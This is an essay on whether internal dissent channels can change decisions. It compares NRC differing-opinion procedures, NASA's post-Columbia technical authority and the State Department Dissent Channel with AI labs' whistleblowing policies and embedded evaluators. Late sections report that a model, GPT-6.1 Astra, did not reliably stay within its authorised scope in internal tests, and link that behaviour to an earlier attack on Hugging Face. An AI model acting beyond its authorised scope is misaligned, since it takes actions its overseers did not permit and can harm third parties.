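Asking a researcher to use her company's internal channels before going public is fair only if those channels can change a decision. A hotline gives her someone to tell, but it may not get her an answer. Some public agencies let staff formally dispute a decision and give them a right to a written reply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has one of the most detailed procedures of this kind, and both the agency and its critics have written a lot about how well it works.

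### The NRC's differing professional opinions

An NRC employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) sets out the steps in a directive:

1. She discusses the disagreement informally with managers, unless something prevents this.
2. She files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and an alternative. She can also suggest members for the review panel.
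3. A programme manager aims to decide within ten working days whether the filing qualifies, and may try to arrange a quick settlement.
4. A panel, normally of three people, takes up the case. One should come from her list if she supplied one. No member should have authority over her and, as far as possible, none should have helped to form the position she disputes.
5. The panel writes a short summary of her concerns and asks her to agree to it.
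6. The panel reports to a senior manager, who doesn't have to follow its advice but must send her a decision with reasons.
7. If the decision calls for further work, a senior manager sets completion dates and tells her about delays.
8. If she is dissatisfied, she can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners who head it.

These steps would have helped the researcher who found the edited logs. Her manager's note left out her request to remove the log permission, an omission that would have been harder to make if she had needed to approve the note. Executives who thought the release mattered more would have had to tell her so in writing. If they had accepted her request, someone would have had a deadline for removing the permission, instead of a line in the minutes reading "follow up after launch". The directive also requires the panel to disregard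 an employee's possible motives, which would help safety researchers whom managers suspect of exaggerating.

But the manager who makes the decision normally heads the office that produced the disputed document, so he judges his own staff's work and perhaps his own. The procedure is also slow. The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 working days. The employee then has 15 working days to appeal, and the appeal can take another 77, for a total of 227 working days, or about 45 weeks. A review panel at the NRC (2002), which proposed the appeal step, had wanted flexible deadlines of at most 120 days. If the invented lab used the current timetable, its model would have been on sale for almost ten months before the researcher got a final answer.

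The NRC expects officials to act sooner if a danger seems immediate. It also has a "non-concurrence" process, which lets employees formally object to a document while it is still a draft. A lab preparing a release needs a process closer to this one. It could keep most of the steps of a differing opinion and shorten the deadlines, for example to two working days for the summary, five for the panel and two for the executive's reply. If the release were three weeks away, that would leave six working days for an appeal. A panel can't do much new testing in five days, but it can establish whether the researcher's request is reasonable.

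### What happened to NRC staff who objected

In December 2016, one of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator out of service. The NRC extended the limit to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, an NRC manager who oversaw inspectors in the region, filed two differing opinions, arguing that the extensions departed from the agency's own rules.

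Lochbaum (2017), who monitored the NRC for an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives a critic's account of the result in *NRC's Decision Making*. Many of the panel's 18 observations supported Pruett. For example, under NRC guidance, staff were not supposed to review requests for periods longer than 14 days, and they had cited the same guidance when they refused a very similar request from another plant. Yet most of the panel concluded that the extensions were justified. One of its four members came from Pruett's list, and management had chosen the other three.

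Lochbaum can't see how the panel reached this conclusion. The majority may have thought that the staff made the right decision but documented it badly, which is a coherent view. But the panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days ended, so even a ruling for Pruett would have come too late to shut down the reactor.

Employees who object often say they suffered for it. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. The first three percentages may come from as few as eight people, since they match six, five and two out of eight. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated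 several of the complaints about reviews.

Surveys of the whole NRC workforce are more reliable, because nearly 80% of staff typically answered them. In the 2015 survey, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Lochbaum also estimates that staff file fewer than a dozen differing opinions a year. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern this way. Some of the other 85% may prefer an informal conversation, but fear is clearly part of the explanation. One NRC engineer told Chase and Hopkins, "If you push, you're not going to get promoted again" (*Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*).

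Critics also complain that managers rarely reverse a decision. Chase and Hopkins describe several cases in which senior officials overruled technical staff, though journalists looking for such cases would find them. Chase and Hopkins also mention 38 petitions filed between 2013 and 2016 that produced no safety fixes, but these went through a separate procedure that is open to the public. Neither the cases nor the petitions show how often differing opinions lead managers to reverse a decision.

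Even a low reversal rate would be hard to interpret, because it leaves out disputes settled informally. Suppose 100 NRC engineers disagree with their managers. Ninety settle the matter informally, and in 60 of those cases the manager gives way. The other ten file differing opinions, and one wins. The formal procedure has a reversal rate of 10%, but the engineers have won 61 of the 100 disputes. The prospect of a formal filing may also have helped persuade some of the managers who gave way.

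In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reviewed these procedures for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns about them. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a good reason to have them, but it isn't evidence that they make reactors safer.

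### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that NASA create a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA now gives certain engineers, safety specialists and medical officers authority over technical standards, which doesn't come from the managers whose projects they check. A manager who wants to waive a technical requirement needs their agreement. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy could place a constraint on launches and then waive it himself.

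NASA also wrote a procedure for dissent. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. If she dissents, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute then goes up through both the project's managers and the technical authority, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He argued that a delay would put pressure on later flights, and that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but didn't appeal, since they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle.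 Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

Their dissent didn't stop the flight, and the safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But Griffin, who had the authority to decide, heard the warning undiluted and explained why he was overruling it. Linda Ham never had to give such an explanation when she ended the search for pictures of Columbia's wing. This is one prominent case involving two very senior officials, so it is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare. Harrison noted that NASA also let staff dissent anonymously, but that it measured how well its procedure worked only through survey questions.

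### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can write to the department's Policy Planning Staff, who pass the message to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The department's long-standing rules called for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbade retaliation. The channel bypasses managers who might shorten or soften a warning, but the rules provide for no independent panel and no appeal.

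On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. On July 14, the US government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, so officials had presumably been planning them already. Kabul fell on August 15 while thousands of people were still trying to leave. The warning had reached someone with the authority to act, but a month was too little time for his reply to make much difference.

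Other uses of the channel changed even less. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Barack Obama didn't order. The next year, about 1,000 signed a message opposing President Donald Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go", which made the rule against retaliation much less reassuring.

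### Do companies with more internal reports stay out of trouble?

The best large study of internal reporting covers ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more heavily tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. In a 2018 summary of an earlier version of the study, Stubben and Welch estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

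One explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case the reporting system might contribute nothing. A company could test this by introducing a new system in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing the two halves a few years later. The reports also cover all kinds of workplace complaints, such as harassment and theft, and few resemble an uncertain finding about an AI model.

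Even so, the study is useful to a lab's board for interpreting a low number of hotline reports. Two reports in a year may be good news, but they could equally mean that employees are afraid or don't trust the hotline. Harrison made a similar point about formal dissent at the NRC, where the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The company promises an anonymous hotline and no retaliation against people who report in good faith, and confirms that staff may report to government authorities. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published that month, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, with reports about that officer passed to the board. Google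 DeepMind's staff can use the general arrangements of its parent company, Alphabet, which include a helpline and a code of conduct that forbids retaliation.

The researcher with the edited logs would be reporting a technical judgement that her managers might reasonably dispute, not misconduct or a broken rule. An NRC employee in that position can ask for an independent panel, a decision that gives reasons, and an appeal. These published policies don't offer the researcher all three. Anthropic's policy comes closest, since staff can comment on a draft Risk Report and the comments go to the board.

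A written promise also isn't evidence that anyone uses the channel, or that using it is safe. It would help to know how many safety reports are made each year, how many lead to a change, and how many of the people who make them are still at the company two years later. None of the three companies appears to publish these figures. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. This shows that someone was checking whether it had kept its promises, but not that the reporting channel works.

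OpenAI could borrow a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Harrison, an FDA official who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. If OpenAI's chief executive had to do the same whenever he overruled the Safety Advisory Group, and send a copy to the board's safety committee, he could still take the risk, but the committee would know about it and his reasons.

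### Internal auditors and outside reviewers

An internal audit team could check whether such rules work. Schuett suggests the team could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. A researcher could then give her memo to someone whose job is to find out why nobody acted on it. Schuett warns that auditors add friction, that they can lose their independence from senior managers, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. An auditor trained in finance might verify that a committee met and took minutes but not notice that its members had misunderstood the edited logs.

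AI companies could improve a lot, at least on paper, by copying one another. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 20% on governance, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 75%. For having a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was zero and Anthropic's was 75%.

Outsiders can also review whether a company follows its safety framework, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish from reviewing whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review would catch a skipped test, but it would probably miss the edited logs, because no threshold covers them. The review's power depends on what happens when the reviewer finds a breach. In the mildest version the company carries on as planned, and in the most comprehensive one it delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Reviewers can also create security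 risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab and see much of what its employees see. According to Hindustan Times, the agreement Anthropic announced with METR in October 2026 covers hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems, but not model architectures. That same month, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems.

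An embedded evaluator might find the memo about the logs while reading internal documents, or notice the edits herself, and could then ask executives what they had done about them. Unlike with a hotline, the researcher wouldn't have to contact an outsider and risk being accused of leaking, as Korbak and his colleagues were. The researcher would still need to feel safe answering the evaluator's questions.

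However, a company can still limit what evaluators tell the public. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from the pilot. Some redactions are reasonable, because a report on a lab's safety systems could help an attacker. But if a company removes two findings out of ten, readers can't tell whether they were minor technical details or the most worrying results. The company could let the evaluator state publicly, without giving details, whether the redactions changed the overall picture.

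An evaluator with access can make it embarrassing to ignore a finding, but the company still decides what to do about it.

### Findings that changed a decision

Labs sometimes change their plans because of their own test results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters that month. OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame (2026). On November 17, about seven weeks after the first report of the delay, OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use. The timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

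This is good evidence that a test result can stop a launch at OpenAI. But the result concerned the same kind of behaviour that had led to the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, so an equally sound finding about an unfamiliar danger might have had less influence.

Anthropic told Axios that it had postponed a stage of pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, to strengthen safety. Exame reported that the company also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reportedly reversed several days of training on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of an internal finding. Discarding a few days of training costs money but probably doesn't break a promise to customers, so a researcher may find it easier to win an argument during training than shortly before a release.

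Outsiders don't know how the findings in the accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra and of Anthropic's postponed training reached the people who acted on them. They also don't know who wrote up the results, how many managers had to agree, or whether anyone used a formal channel. In his testimony, Zico Kolter identified the committee that asked OpenAI for two delays, but the public doesn't know whether an employee's memo prompted either request.

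A lab could fill these gaps by publishing a short history of such a decision after the release, with the technical secrets removed. The NRC keeps the file on each differing opinion for 30 years. It makes some of these files public, including the one on Palo Verde, which is partly why outsiders know more about the NRC's failures than about the labs' successes.
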